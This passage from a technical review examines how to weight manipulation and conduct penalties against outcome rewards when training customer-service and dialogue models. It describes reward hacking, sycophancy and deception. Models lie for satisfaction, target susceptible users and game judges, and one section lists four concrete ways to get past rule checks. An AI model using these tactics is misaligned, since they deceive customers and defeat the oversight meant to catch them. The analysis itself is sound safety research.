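Capping the outcome score could help a great deal when the judge is weak. Suppose the reward counts every outcome above 0.70 as 0.70. The false promise then loses its advantage on outcome. With the judge that catches only 25% of lies, it scores 0.70 − 0.25w, while the honest explanation scores 0.70 − 0.20w. The honest explanation now scores higher at any weight w between 0 and 2, whereas no weight worked without the cap. But the cap has to be quite accurate. At 0.80, the false promise keeps half of its advantage, and again no weight makes the honest explanation score higher.

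The right cap also varies between complaints. An honest model might bring a customer entitled to a full refund to 0.95, but a general cap of 0.70 would give it no reason to go above 0.70. Moskovitz and colleagues' method holds the average score at a target instead of limiting each score, so a customer service model could meet the target by leaving some customers dissatisfied and deceiving others.

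### Normalising each score before adding

The remaining method concerns scale. Training usually subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If the designer adds the criteria together first, this division can hide useful differences. Liu and colleagues give an example with two replies and two yes-or-no criteria. If one reply meets neither criterion, the other gets a training signal of +0.71 whether it meets one criterion or both.

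Adding first also lets the score with the largest range dominate, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out. A mood score from 0 to 100 would outweigh a violation flag of 0 or 1 unless the weights made up for the difference. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a further problem with adjustable penalties. Raising the penalty on one behaviour changes the spread of the totals, and dividing by this new spread alters the influence of the outcome score and every other constraint.

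Liu and colleagues' solution is to normalise each criterion separately within the group and add the results afterwards. For a hybrid reward, the training signal is then:

S = z(O) − w₁z(M) − w₂z(K)

Here z is the distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Liu and colleagues also rescale the totals across all the groups in a training step, which leaves their order unchanged. With a perfect judge and both weights set to 1, the four ways of handling the late delivery score as follows before that rescaling:

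| Handling | z(O) | z(M) | z(K) | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest explanation | −0.04 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.96 |
| False promise | +0.63 | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| Full refund and credit | +0.80 | −0.50 | +1.50 | −0.20 |
| Cold recital | −1.40 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Only the honest explanation gets a positive signal, so only it becomes more likely.

The drawback is that the weights stop being exchange rates. To deter the lie in this group, the weight on manipulation has to exceed 0.34, not 0.20. Suppose that in another group, three honest replies each leave the customer at 0.70 and one lie leaves them at 0.71. Normalising makes that difference of 0.01 as large as the difference between lying and not lying, so the weight has to exceed 1 to deter the lie. The model could therefore learn to lie for a trivial gain in mood. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that replies with equal weighted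 totals no longer receive equal signals, but presents this as a benefit because the signal keeps more information about each criterion.

The manipulation flag also provides no signal when every conversation in a group contains a lie. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that separate normalisation is still implicit weighting, so conflicting goals can interfere with each other during training.

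Separate normalisation can be combined with the other rules. Liu and colleagues used it with their gate on correctness, and Girgis and colleagues used it with adjustable penalties. In a simple grid game, a driving simulation and maths problems, the latter combination satisfied the constraints better than adding the scores before normalising, with equal or better task performance. None of these tests involved a counterpart whose satisfaction a model could raise by lying.

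### Which rule suits which constraint

An average cap suits vouchers because a voucher costs the company the same whoever receives it, and overspending on one customer does no harm if the company spends less on others. The company can also count vouchers exactly, though it should leave out those it owed customers.

Other kinds of capitulation need different treatment. If the AI blames the courier to please a customer, fair treatment of other couriers does not make up for it, so a rule applied to each conversation makes more sense than an average. But fault is hard to judge, so a gate would withhold the reward from many replies that rightly support the customer. A moderate penalty that applies only when the judge finds the customer at fault is probably safer. A gate is reasonable for facts that the order record can settle.

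A cap on the average rate of manipulation can still allow the worst harm. A 2% cap allows 200 manipulative conversations in 10,000. These could be scattered at random, or they could be every conversation with the most susceptible 2% of users. Williams and colleagues' models learned to identify a group of that size. Training would tend to concentrate manipulation on susceptible users, because it raises the outcome score most among people who respond to it.

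In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem, which they call safety compensation. Their cost scores can be negative for very safe replies. If one reply scores −10 and another +5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a cap of zero although the second reply is unsafe. They started with a model that met such a cap even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training on the average cost did not make it safer, but training that counted every negative cost as zero reduced the number of unsafe replies.

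That remedy would not help with a yes-or-no manipulation flag, which is never negative. A designer could instead set a separate cap for each group of users. Lamb and colleagues similarly set a separate cap for each size of budget, so that a model couldn't offset violations of tight budgets with good behaviour on generous ones. But the designer would have to know in advance which users are susceptible.

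This supports a rule that applies to every conversation, and some people would go further and prohibit manipulation absolutely. A penalty weight implies that a lie is acceptable if it pleases the customer enough, and training reinforces exactly those lies. Satisfying other customers also doesn't help the person who waited all evening for a manager's call. Anthropic's rule that a business may not turn the AI against its users' basic interests is likewise a limit that other benefits can't outweigh.

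Training can only act on what the judge detects. A stricter judge usually catches more lies but also flags more honest apologies, so the designer has to decide how many honest replies to lose for each extra lie caught. Even someone who gives no value to satisfaction gained by lying faces this choice. Enforcing a rule on every response is also difficult. *Safe RLHF* (2023) started with such a rule but replaced it with one that applies on average, because the safety of every possible response could not be guaranteed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* warns that enforcement on each response makes training brittle because it has to focus on the worst case.

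A gate still involves a trade-off, but that does not justify letting a high outcome score offset manipulation. A designer who prohibits manipulation can choose how strict the judge should be by weighing missed lies against wrongly flagged honest replies, without counting a deceived customer's good mood as a benefit.

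## What training runs show about the weights

Invented scores can illustrate how a rule works, but measuring how far a penalty moves an actual policy requires training several models that differ only in the penalty. Gao and colleagues at Meituan have come closest to doing this for complaints, with a system called InteractCS-RL.

### Satisfaction, conduct and a cap on vouchers

Their agent cannot refund money or send another meal. It can talk and, at most once per conversation, issue a voucher. The reward for its turn t is:

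r(t) = O + P(t) − λV(t)

O is the simulated customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, and every turn gets the same O. P(t) is a conduct score for turn t alone. V(t) is 1 if the agent issues a voucher on turn t and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty weight. Training adds the parts before normalising the total, which can hide differences between criteria.

For the conduct score, a language model gives each turn 0, 0.5 or 1 on four principles:

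- The reply suits this kind of customer, for instance by calming a hostile one quickly.
- It suits the stage of the conversation, for instance by asking what went wrong before offering anything.
- It is short, factual and free of stock phrases.
- It follows the business rules, such as offering no voucher until there is enough information to judge the complaint.

The published settings give a weight of 0.25 per principle, though they list only three weights for the four principles.

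The researchers wanted vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations. The simple way of updating the penalty weight tends to overshoot and swing back, so they used this update instead:

new λ = λ + K(P)e + K(I)Σe + K(D)Δe

Here e is the current voucher rate minus 0.30, Σe is the sum of these excesses so far, and Δe is the change in the excess since the last step. The weight has to stay between 0 and 5. Engineers call this a PID controller, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The sum corrects a small excess that persists, and the change term makes the penalty climb more slowly once vouchers start to fall. Suppose the voucher rate is 50% at the first step and 40% at the second. The sum is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and with the published setting of 0.07 it adds 0.021 to the weight. The change term, with a setting of 0.2, subtracts 0.020.

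In training, the penalty spiked once early and voucher use dropped over the first 40 steps. Voucher use then gradually rose again to about 28% while the penalty stayed low. With a cap of 20%, the agent hit the limit again around step 60 and the penalty spiked a second time.

The most useful results come from variants of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. The test used 80 simulated customers and ran three times. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customers in the test, but a different model played them in training, so the scores do not simply reflect the quirks of the model used in training.

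| Version | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 30.8% | 2.74 |
| No voucher penalty | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed penalty weight | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Conduct scores alone | 41.2% | 2.42 |

A version that replaced the PID controller with a simpler update settled at 34.5%. The larger 14-billion-parameter model, trained with the full method, did better than any of these, at 27.5% and 3.05.

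Some of these gaps are small. Across 240 conversations per version, the voucher penalty reduced the number of vouchers from 93 to 74. The full method's satisfaction score is 0.14 higher than that of the version without a penalty, but it varied by about 0.10 between repeats of the test. The repeats also used the same trained model, so they don't measure how much a second training run would have differed.

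The comparison with a fixed weight is weaker than it looks because Gao and colleagues report only one such weight, and it was heavy. They conclude that a fixed penalty suppresses vouchers too much and harms the customer's experience, but a lighter weight might have brought the voucher rate near 30% with comparable satisfaction. The fixed-weight version was also the only one in the table that kept vouchers under the cap. The full method exceeded the cap slightly here and by more with easier customers, who got vouchers in 34.6% of conversations. The PID controller's clear advantage is convenience, because the company can set the rate it wants without searching for the weight that produces it.

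### Why satisfaction rose under the cap

Customer satisfaction was higher with the penalty (2.74) than without it (2.60), even though the agent handed out fewer vouchers. Chance could account for some of the difference. The most likely other explanation is that these customers did not much want vouchers. The test set behind the table consists mainly of people who insist on a full refund and refuse coupons, and the agent cannot give refunds. Vouchers also did little for satisfaction when large general-purpose models not trained for the task issued them. LongCat-Flash issued one in 93.3% of conversations and scored 2.18 for satisfaction, while Qwen3-235B issued one in 91.9% and scored 1.73.

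The penalty may also have helped the model learn. A policy that offers a voucher whenever a customer complains gets little practice at anything else. An early spike in the penalty would push it towards asking questions and explaining, and once it had learned to do these well, the penalty could fade without the policy going back to offering vouchers by default. The training curves are consistent with this explanation, as is the poor result for the fixed weight, which would have kept discouraging vouchers even where they helped. But nobody has tested the explanation, for instance by switching the penalty off halfway through training.

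If customers didn't value the vouchers, we can learn little from the result about the harder kind of capitulation. In the late-delivery example, the giveaway scores well because the customer gets exactly what they demanded. If an agent could grant full refunds, they would probably raise satisfaction a great deal, and capping them would then lower satisfaction noticeably.

### What the conduct scores leave out

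None of the four principles is about whether the agent manipulated the customer. The third comes closest, because a reply scores zero under it for promising something the agent cannot deliver. One example in the judge's instructions is a promise that a manager will call, which is the same lie as in the late-delivery case.

A false promise gets the same zero as a reply that runs to three sentences or repeats an earlier apology word for word. If the weight is 0.25 and the researchers divide satisfaction by 5 to turn it into a fraction, the lie increases the reward for that turn when it raises the customer's final satisfaction by more than 1.25 points. A furious customer who believes that a refund is on its way could easily move that far. The penalty may be a little larger, since a judge might also mark the lie down on another principle.

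The judge also misses some of these promises. In an annotated sample conversation, an agent told a customer waiting for food that it would send an update once the order left the restaurant. The agent cannot contact anyone after the chat, and its instructions forbid saying that it will, but the judge gave the reply full marks on the third principle. Later in the conversation, the agent promised a refund, and the judge did give that reply a zero.

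The agent's instructions require it to deceive the customer by never revealing that it is an AI and by acting purely as a human member of staff. In the final evaluation, up to 4 of the 28 points for communication depend on this deception. A designer who counts misleading the customer as manipulation would have to mark the agent down for it.

### Penalties that a program can check

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, instead penalize only acts that a program can detect with certainty. Li works at Pine AI, a company whose assistant calls businesses on its customers' behalf. Such an agent should not call someone who has asked not to be contacted, call outside business hours or skip a bank's identity checks. Breaking these rules often gets a result faster, so a reward based only on the result teaches the agent to break them.

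A program can easily detect that an agent has called at midnight, but it can't determine whether a half-finished conversation is going well. They therefore conclude that developers should use reliable checks for penalties and leave the outcome reward to measure success. After each action, their program applies a penalty if the action broke a rule and a credit if it fulfilled a duty, such as completing the identity check. Training normalises these scores separately from the outcome reward and then adds the two.

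The penalties also help when the outcome gives no guidance. A group of attempts teaches the policy something only if their rewards differ. If the reward R is the outcome O plus β times a score Φ for how the agent went about the task, the spread of rewards within a group is:

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

When all attempts succeed or all fail, O is constant and the first and last terms are zero, so the policy can learn only from differences in Φ. For a complaints agent, this would matter in a group where every customer ended up equally content, some because the agent was honest and others because it lied.

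The main result comes from TerminalBench, where a model completes tasks by typing shell commands into a computer. A violation is a destructive command, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. In Qwen3-4B, a small model trained five times with the penalties and five times without, the penalties cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive commands rose from about 4 per episode to about 13, so the model wasn't avoiding violations simply by doing less. Success rates were 9.7% with the penalties and 12.2% without, a gap well within the variation between runs. But the model failed about nine tasks in ten either way, which left little room for its success rate to fall, so this is weak evidence that the penalties don't reduce success. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test a more capable model.

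### The inaction trap and four design rules

Penalising errors without rewarding success teaches the model to do nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, to prove theorems, penalising steps that produced an error and giving no reward for finishing a proof. Success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid the penalty by attempting nothing. Adding a credit for progress rescued one run of three.

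They draw four rules from this and their other experiments:

1. Penalise specific acts that a program can verify, and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for doing the right thing in the same situation.
4. Make sure that the model sometimes does the right thing early in training, if necessary by showing it a few examples, and choose a target it can't game.

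In a conversation, coldly reciting the refund clause is like doing nothing, since it breaks no rule and helps nobody. Li and Shi saw something similar in a simulation of airline customer service, where they applied general rules such as confirming before making a change. The policy learned to avoid breaking that rule by never attempting a change, and within a few rounds of training it was no longer useful.

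The third rule suggests pairing the penalty for false claims about a booking with a credit for admitting that the booking failed, so that honesty would earn more than changing the subject. The formulas for combining scores do not include such a credit. Under the fourth rule, the credit would have no effect on a policy that never admits a failure in training, because there would be no admissions to reinforce.

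### Which rules of conversation a program could check

Destructive shell commands are an easy target. Some rules of conversation resemble them, because a breach leaves a trace in the company's records:

| Rule | What a program could compare |
|---|---|
| Do not contact someone who has opted out | The call log and the customer's contact preferences |
| Do not say that a booking or voucher went through when it failed | The reply and the booking or voucher system's response |
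| Do not promise a callback unless one is scheduled | The reply and the schedule |
| Do not grant more than the customer is owed | The payment, the order record and the refund rules |
| Do not use guilt to make someone drop a fair claim | Nothing in the records |

Only the first and fourth are as easy to check as a shell command. For the second and third, something has to recognise a claim or a promise in ordinary language before the program can look it up. A company could make the agent declare each promise in a separate field, as Meituan's agent has to state its action in a tag beside its reply, but it would still need a language model to catch promises the agent makes in the reply but leaves out of the field.

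Most of the problems are in the last row. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false claims about bookings, their model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. A program that compared replies with the booking system would have caught the false claims but not this new behavior.

Li and Shi's customer service results are less encouraging than the shell command results. On the airline tasks, training on the outcome alone raised the average reward from 0.09 to 0.50. Training with added rules from the airline's policy, such as making no changes to a basic-economy ticket, raised it only from 0.10 to 0.35. The researchers' explanation is that such rules determine which changes are permitted but not which one the customer wants. That is reasonable, but task reward is an odd way to judge a constraint, because a company might accept a somewhat lower success rate in exchange for far fewer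 breaches. These figures don't include the number of breaches.

Li and Shi also had a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, flag its own violations while training in a consumer service simulation. It caught all of them, but about 6% of its flags were wrong. Training on these flags left 0.94 violations per episode and no successful tasks. Training on flags from a program left 0.38 violations per episode and a 33% success rate, though the spread between runs suggests that nearly all the success came from one of the three runs. Li and Shi attribute the self-judged model's worse results to the false alarms, and warn that using a learned judge only shifts the gaming to the judge.

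That result would be a problem for penalties on manipulation, which depend on a model's judgement, if it held everywhere, but it came from a severe test. The judge was as small as the policy, and the tasks were so hard that the penalty was the only useful signal. Training succeeded with Meituan's judge, which was a larger, separate model used alongside a satisfaction score. A modest rate of false alarms is probably tolerable when something else in the reward gives the policy an incentive to keep attempting the task.

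### Weights in training for social dialogue

Researchers who train models for other kinds of conversation have also had to choose weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, trained small models to pursue a private goal, such as getting a friend to play faster at a board game, without damaging the relationship. The outcome reward is 1 if the model reaches its own goal, so the counterpart's interests come in only through the conduct scores. A judge scores each turn on six dimensions:

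- progress towards the goal
- choice of tactics
- handling of the other person's feelings
- staying in character
- coherence
- the quality of the turn as conversation

Conduct has a weight of 0.3 and the outcome a weight of 1, but the model receives the conduct reward on every turn and the outcome reward only once. The balance between them therefore depends on the number of turns. If the model speaks ten times, conduct can add up to 3, three times the value of reaching the goal, before any discount for later turns.

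The researchers chose 0.3 and 1 by grid search and report only that pair. They do report what happened when they removed parts of the reward or divided the conduct score differently. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B in conversation with GPT-5.5. Relationship change is a judge's estimate, from −1 to 1, of how much the other party's opinion of the model has improved by the end.

| Version | Goal reached | Relationship change |
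|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Outcome reward only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Conduct added, six equal weights | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Conduct added, best constant weights | 60.9% | 0.468 |
| Conduct added, weights that change by stage | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| As above, without the score for feelings | 61.8% | 0.401 |

In the version with changing weights, the judge classifies the conversation as early, middle or late. Rapport gets more weight early, progress towards the goal gets more in the middle, and the two are balanced at the end. Equal weights account for about half of the improvement over the outcome reward alone, and the changing weights for the rest.

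The last row is the most relevant to hybrid rewards. Trained without the score for feelings, the model still reached its goal nearly as often, but the other party thought less of it than of the untrained model. A reward that omits the counterpart can therefore do damage that barely shows in the remaining scores.

None of the six dimensions concerns truth, so a well-judged lie could score highly on all of them. The judge's instructions do include a warning about capitulation, which is that pleasing the other party can mean giving up on one's own goal. Even so, Wang and colleagues list excessive compromise as a remaining weakness and suggest setting a minimum that the model must secure for itself.

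### A veto in dementia care

Caring for someone with dementia puts comfort and conduct into frequent conflict. A patient may refuse medicine because they believe they have already taken it, and agreeing would calm them. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a caregiver model, Qwen3.5-9B, on conversations with a simulated patient. They call the method T²-GRPO. It uses five scores:

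- whether the caregiver advanced the care task and resolved the disagreement about facts
- whether the caregiver treated the patient with dignity, with deductions for baby talk and for agreeing uncritically
- the patient's state at the end
- the change in the patient's distress on each turn
- the change in the patient's resistance on each turn

Training converts each score into a rank within its group, from −1 to 1, and adds the ranks with equal weight. Three of the five scores measure how the patient feels or reacts and only one measures conduct, so choosing equal weights prioritizes the patient's reactions, giving them three times the total weight of conduct.

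A separate judge looks for serious safety violations, such as approving something dangerous. If it finds one, every turn in the conversation gets the same negative value, −λ, in place of its ranks. The researchers say this always puts an unsafe conversation below a safe one, but five ranks can sum to −5, so this is true only if λ is greater than 5.

They added the parts of the method one at a time to an existing method that normalises each score separately. Care quality runs from 0 to 1, and the last column is the share of conversations with a serious violation.

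| Version | Care quality | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate normalisation only | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| Veto added | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Ranks and per-turn scores added | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| All three added | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto accounted for most of the safety improvement. Used alone, it slightly lowered the quality of care, perhaps through a mild form of the caution that Li and Shi describe, but combined with the richer scores it caused no measurable loss. The test covered 200 simulated scenarios, so the drop in the violation rate from 7.6% to 2.1% means about 11 fewer violations. A different model from the training judge produced the final scores, and ten caregivers and domain experts preferred the trained model's conversations to those from the comparison methods.

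The veto has two gaps as a constraint on manipulation. It covers coercion only when the patient becomes more agitated, so it misses pressure that works without making the patient more agitated. It also does not require honesty. The caregiver's instructions offer ten recognised techniques, including "therapeutic fibbing", or telling a comforting untruth. Some clinicians use it, and Song and colleagues had reason to include it, but a delivery company could hardly use this reward unchanged.

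### Priorities that change with every turn

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE, a method that resets the weights on every turn. CARE divides empathy into understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. Before each reply, a trained model reads the conversation, assigns the three parts weights that add up to 1, and writes specific criteria for each. A judge then scores the reply against those criteria. If someone is in distress, most of the weight might go to acknowledgement at first and shift to practical help later.

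CARE replaces RLVER's mood reward altogether, so the policy never trains on how the simulated person ends up feeling. It nevertheless did far better than RLVER on the Sentient Benchmark, which measures that feeling. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, RLVER scored 46.5 and the version trained with CARE scored 91.4. With GPT-5.5, the scores were 65.0 and 96.5. (RLVER's best run had scored 79.2 in its own paper's test, so the choice of judge matters a great deal.)

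At Meituan, by contrast, customers were less satisfied with the version trained on conduct alone than with the full method. The results probably differ because the two teams defined conduct differently. CARE's criteria describe what makes a distressed person feel supported, whereas half of Meituan's concern procedure and business rules. Conduct scores can substitute for an outcome score if they measure the behavior that produces the outcome, but then they no longer restrain the pursuit of that outcome. The comparison also involves several changes at once, including a different judge and a move from one reward per conversation to one per turn, so it does not isolate the effect of changing the weights.

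CARE's weights are partly learned from human preferences. Annotators compared pairs of replies, and training encouraged the weighting model to give the most weight to whichever kind of support appeared most often in the reply they preferred. If people tend to prefer being told that they are right, the learned weights could favour replies that do this. Huang and colleagues' reward adapts to the person but includes no separate check on whether the support is deserved.

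### A new signal in a deployed model

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the one well-documented case in which a change to a mixture of rewards reached the public. The company says that the choice of reward signals and their weights shapes how a model behaves. It believes that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy.

A developer can weaken a signal in this way without changing its weight. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 below an honest one on the existing signals combined. If it scores 0.3 above the honest one on the new signal, its total is 0.1 higher, and training begins to reinforce flattery even though the old penalty is unchanged.

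OpenAI also says that the changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial when tested alone. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release the model was dedicated to sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. The evidence this gives that users' approval can overwhelm a restraint is better than that from any simulation, but it is a poor guide to the right weight, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published the reward weights.

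### What the runs establish, and the missing comparisons

In the ablations, leaving out a criterion usually worsened the behaviour it was meant to govern. Vouchers became more common without the voucher penalty, relationships suffered without the score for feelings, and unsafe conversations were about three times as common without the veto. RLVP, and less directly the caregiver model, also provide fair evidence that a constraint works better when the policy has a strong incentive to keep helping.

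There is much less evidence for any particular weight. Meituan used a controller to find its penalty, the SocialRL team used a grid search, and the caregiver team weighted its ranks equally. Each number suits one task, one scale and one simulated partner, so it can't be assumed to work in another system.

Given the late-delivery example, the most obvious missing experiment is to train the same policy several times on a counterpart's satisfaction, raising the penalty on manipulation each time, and to report how often the policy lies and how satisfied the counterparts are. Abdulhai and colleagues combined a deception score with a task reward, but that reward measured the speaker's success rather than the listener's satisfaction. No published run appears to compare a penalty, a gate and a cap on manipulation in the same conversations. The published runs also don't appear to vary the judge's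 accuracy along with the weight, although the arithmetic suggests that the best weight depends heavily on how often the judge is wrong.

Nobody seems to have repeated Meituan's comparison using an agent that can give customers what they demand, where firmness would lower satisfaction. And except for OpenAI, which was not running an experiment on weights, all of these teams trained on simulated counterparts, who cannot report later that a promise was broken, such as a manager's call that never came.

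## How process constraints are gamed, and what reduces it

Once a conduct score counts towards the reward, a policy can raise that score by behaving better or by doing something easier that scores just as well, and training reinforces whichever occurs first.

### Four routes past a rule

Suppose the delivery company rewards its AI for keeping customers happy and also scores it on a short list of rules. The AI could get round the rules in four ways:

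- It satisfies the wording of a rule and ignores the purpose. The rule tells it to acknowledge feelings, so it opens every reply with "I completely understand how frustrating this must be", whatever the customer wrote.
- It exploits the judge's errors. The judge always flags "a manager will call you tonight" but mistakes "your case is with our management team" for a harmless status update. The AI switches to the status update, although no manager has the case.
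- It makes up for a serious violation with easy points. It loses one point for promising a refund that won't come, and gains four for using the customer's name, apologising, explaining the delay and offering further help.
- It moves to conduct that no rule names. The rules forbid false statements, so it says truthfully that managers often phone customers about cases like this one, and the customer waits for a call.

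*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives similar examples from other tasks. A model can satisfy a safety rule by announcing that it has ensured safety or by adding a stock line about consulting a doctor.

A better judge would fix only one of the four problems, the fake status update, because only that one depends on a mistake by the judge. Even a perfect judge would pass the stock phrase, which does acknowledge feelings, and the remark about managers, which is true. Those two problems come from the rules themselves, and the easy points come from how the designer adds the rules up.

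Better judges who regrade the conversations under the same rules will find only the training judge's mistakes. To find faults in the rules themselves, a developer also needs judges who have never seen those rules.

### What a stronger judge did and did not cure

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI made both comparisons in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, such as facts the answer should mention. A judge marked whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers.

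To measure gaming, the researchers examined the model every 25 training steps and calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Counting only new credit measures what the model is currently learning. The panel's models also compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on a scale from 1 to 7, without seeing the criteria.

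| Training judge | Subject | New credit that the panel rejected | Change in overall quality, judged without the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

Late in training, the weak judge gave most of its new credit for criteria that the answers did not meet. Such credit also rose in larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

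The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was little help in predicting this. On a separate set of answers marked by medical experts, the weak judge's agreement with the experts was 76.3 out of 100, and the stronger judge's was 80.2, about the same as the panel members'. This four-point gap became very large in training, probably because the policy kept repeating whatever the weak judge wrongly accepted. The earlier arithmetic on penalty weights assumed that a judge catches a fixed share of lies, but that share could fall during training.

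The judges made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted answers that met only some parts of a criterion, treated a point as stated when the answer only hinted at it, or accepted a related point or a mention of the topic instead of the required point. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. A rule that the AI must apologise and explain the delay would invite the first kind of mistake, because a judge might accept a reply that only apologises.

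The stronger judge did not fix faults in the criteria. In the medical run that used it, judges applying the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without the criteria preferred the original model on 78.4%. These figures, which Shan and Shao repeat correctly, come from one of four runs. In that run, training made the answers more complete (+1.07 on the 7-point scale) but less accurate (−0.85) and far less concise (−2.91).

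The judges without the criteria weren't neutral either. The researchers instructed them to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors, which is close to how the two models differed. That preference may be right, but the researchers chose it. They also trained each configuration only once.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without them. Under the weak judge, this likelihood stopped improving at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

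### Why it is easier to fake an apology than to fake honesty

The criteria Mahmoud and colleagues used put 90.2% of the weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on things it should avoid or get right. Training raised the share of criteria met in the first group from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met in the second group slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%.

A model can game a requirement to include something by writing more, because one sentence anywhere in the reply can satisfy it. If a lenient judge independently mistakes each generic sentence for the required content 10% of the time, a reply with ten generic sentences has a 65% chance of getting credit (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Prohibitions make longer replies riskier for the model, since each added sentence could break the rule.

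A designer can also list in advance most of what a good reply should contain, but not all the ways it could mislead, so lists tend to fill up with requirements rather than prohibitions. When a model responds to complaints, a rule against false promises is harder to fake than a rule requiring empathy, although the model can still satisfy it by doing nothing useful (the inaction trap).

### Criteria that must all hold

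*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the same reversal mainly to adding up points from separate criteria, which lets a model miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with advice nobody asked for. After training on a sum of medical criteria, a small model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for that case.

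The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups. The reward is:

R = (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

W is the total weight of the criteria in a group. S is 1 if all of them hold and 0 otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

The researchers compared this with other changes to the reward. "Coverage" is the score on detailed criteria specific to each question, the kind that training rewards. "Appropriateness" is the score on physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training.

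| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Added up, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Whole list judged at once | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

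Changing the weights or shortening the answers hardly helped. Grouping the criteria helped, but asking the judge for one verdict on the whole list worked equally well. A version that gave partial credit within each group also reached 36.3, so the improvement does not seem to depend on the strict all-or-nothing rule. In all three methods, no criterion earns points entirely on its own.

None of them restored appropriateness to its starting level. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same data did much better, at 66.3 with similar coverage, but it lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points. Sorting the criteria happens once, before training, so it adds no overhead when the model is in use. The researchers did not measure how much overhead it adds to judging.

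Part of the problem remains because group scores are still added together. Take five equally weighted criteria for the late delivery: use the customer's name, apologise, offer further help, explain the delay truthfully, and promise nothing that won't happen. An honest but brusque reply that omits the name and the offer scores 0.6, while a charming reply that breaks only the rule on promises scores 0.8. Suppose the designer puts the first three criteria into a courtesy group and the last two into an honesty group, and each group scores only if all its criteria are met. The charming reply still wins, by 0.6 to 0.4. With all five in one group, both replies score zero and the policy learns nothing from comparing them. Grouping protects honesty here only if the honesty group outweighs the courtesy group; otherwise the designer needs a gate.

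The researchers also tested the incentives before any training by editing the original model's answers and rescoring them. When the reward was the sum of the scores for each criterion, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about 1 point. A company could test its own reward by deleting the explanation from a good conversation, or adding a false promise, and checking how much the score changes.

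### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, without changing the criteria themselves. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are comparable. The idea is that a trick for satisfying one criterion raises the reward only some of the time, while a generally better answer scores well on almost any selection of criteria.

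Let c be the amount by which each criterion puts an answer ahead of its group, and f the share of criteria dropped. The answer's total lead then has:

average = (1 − f) × Σc

variance = f(1 − f) × Σc²

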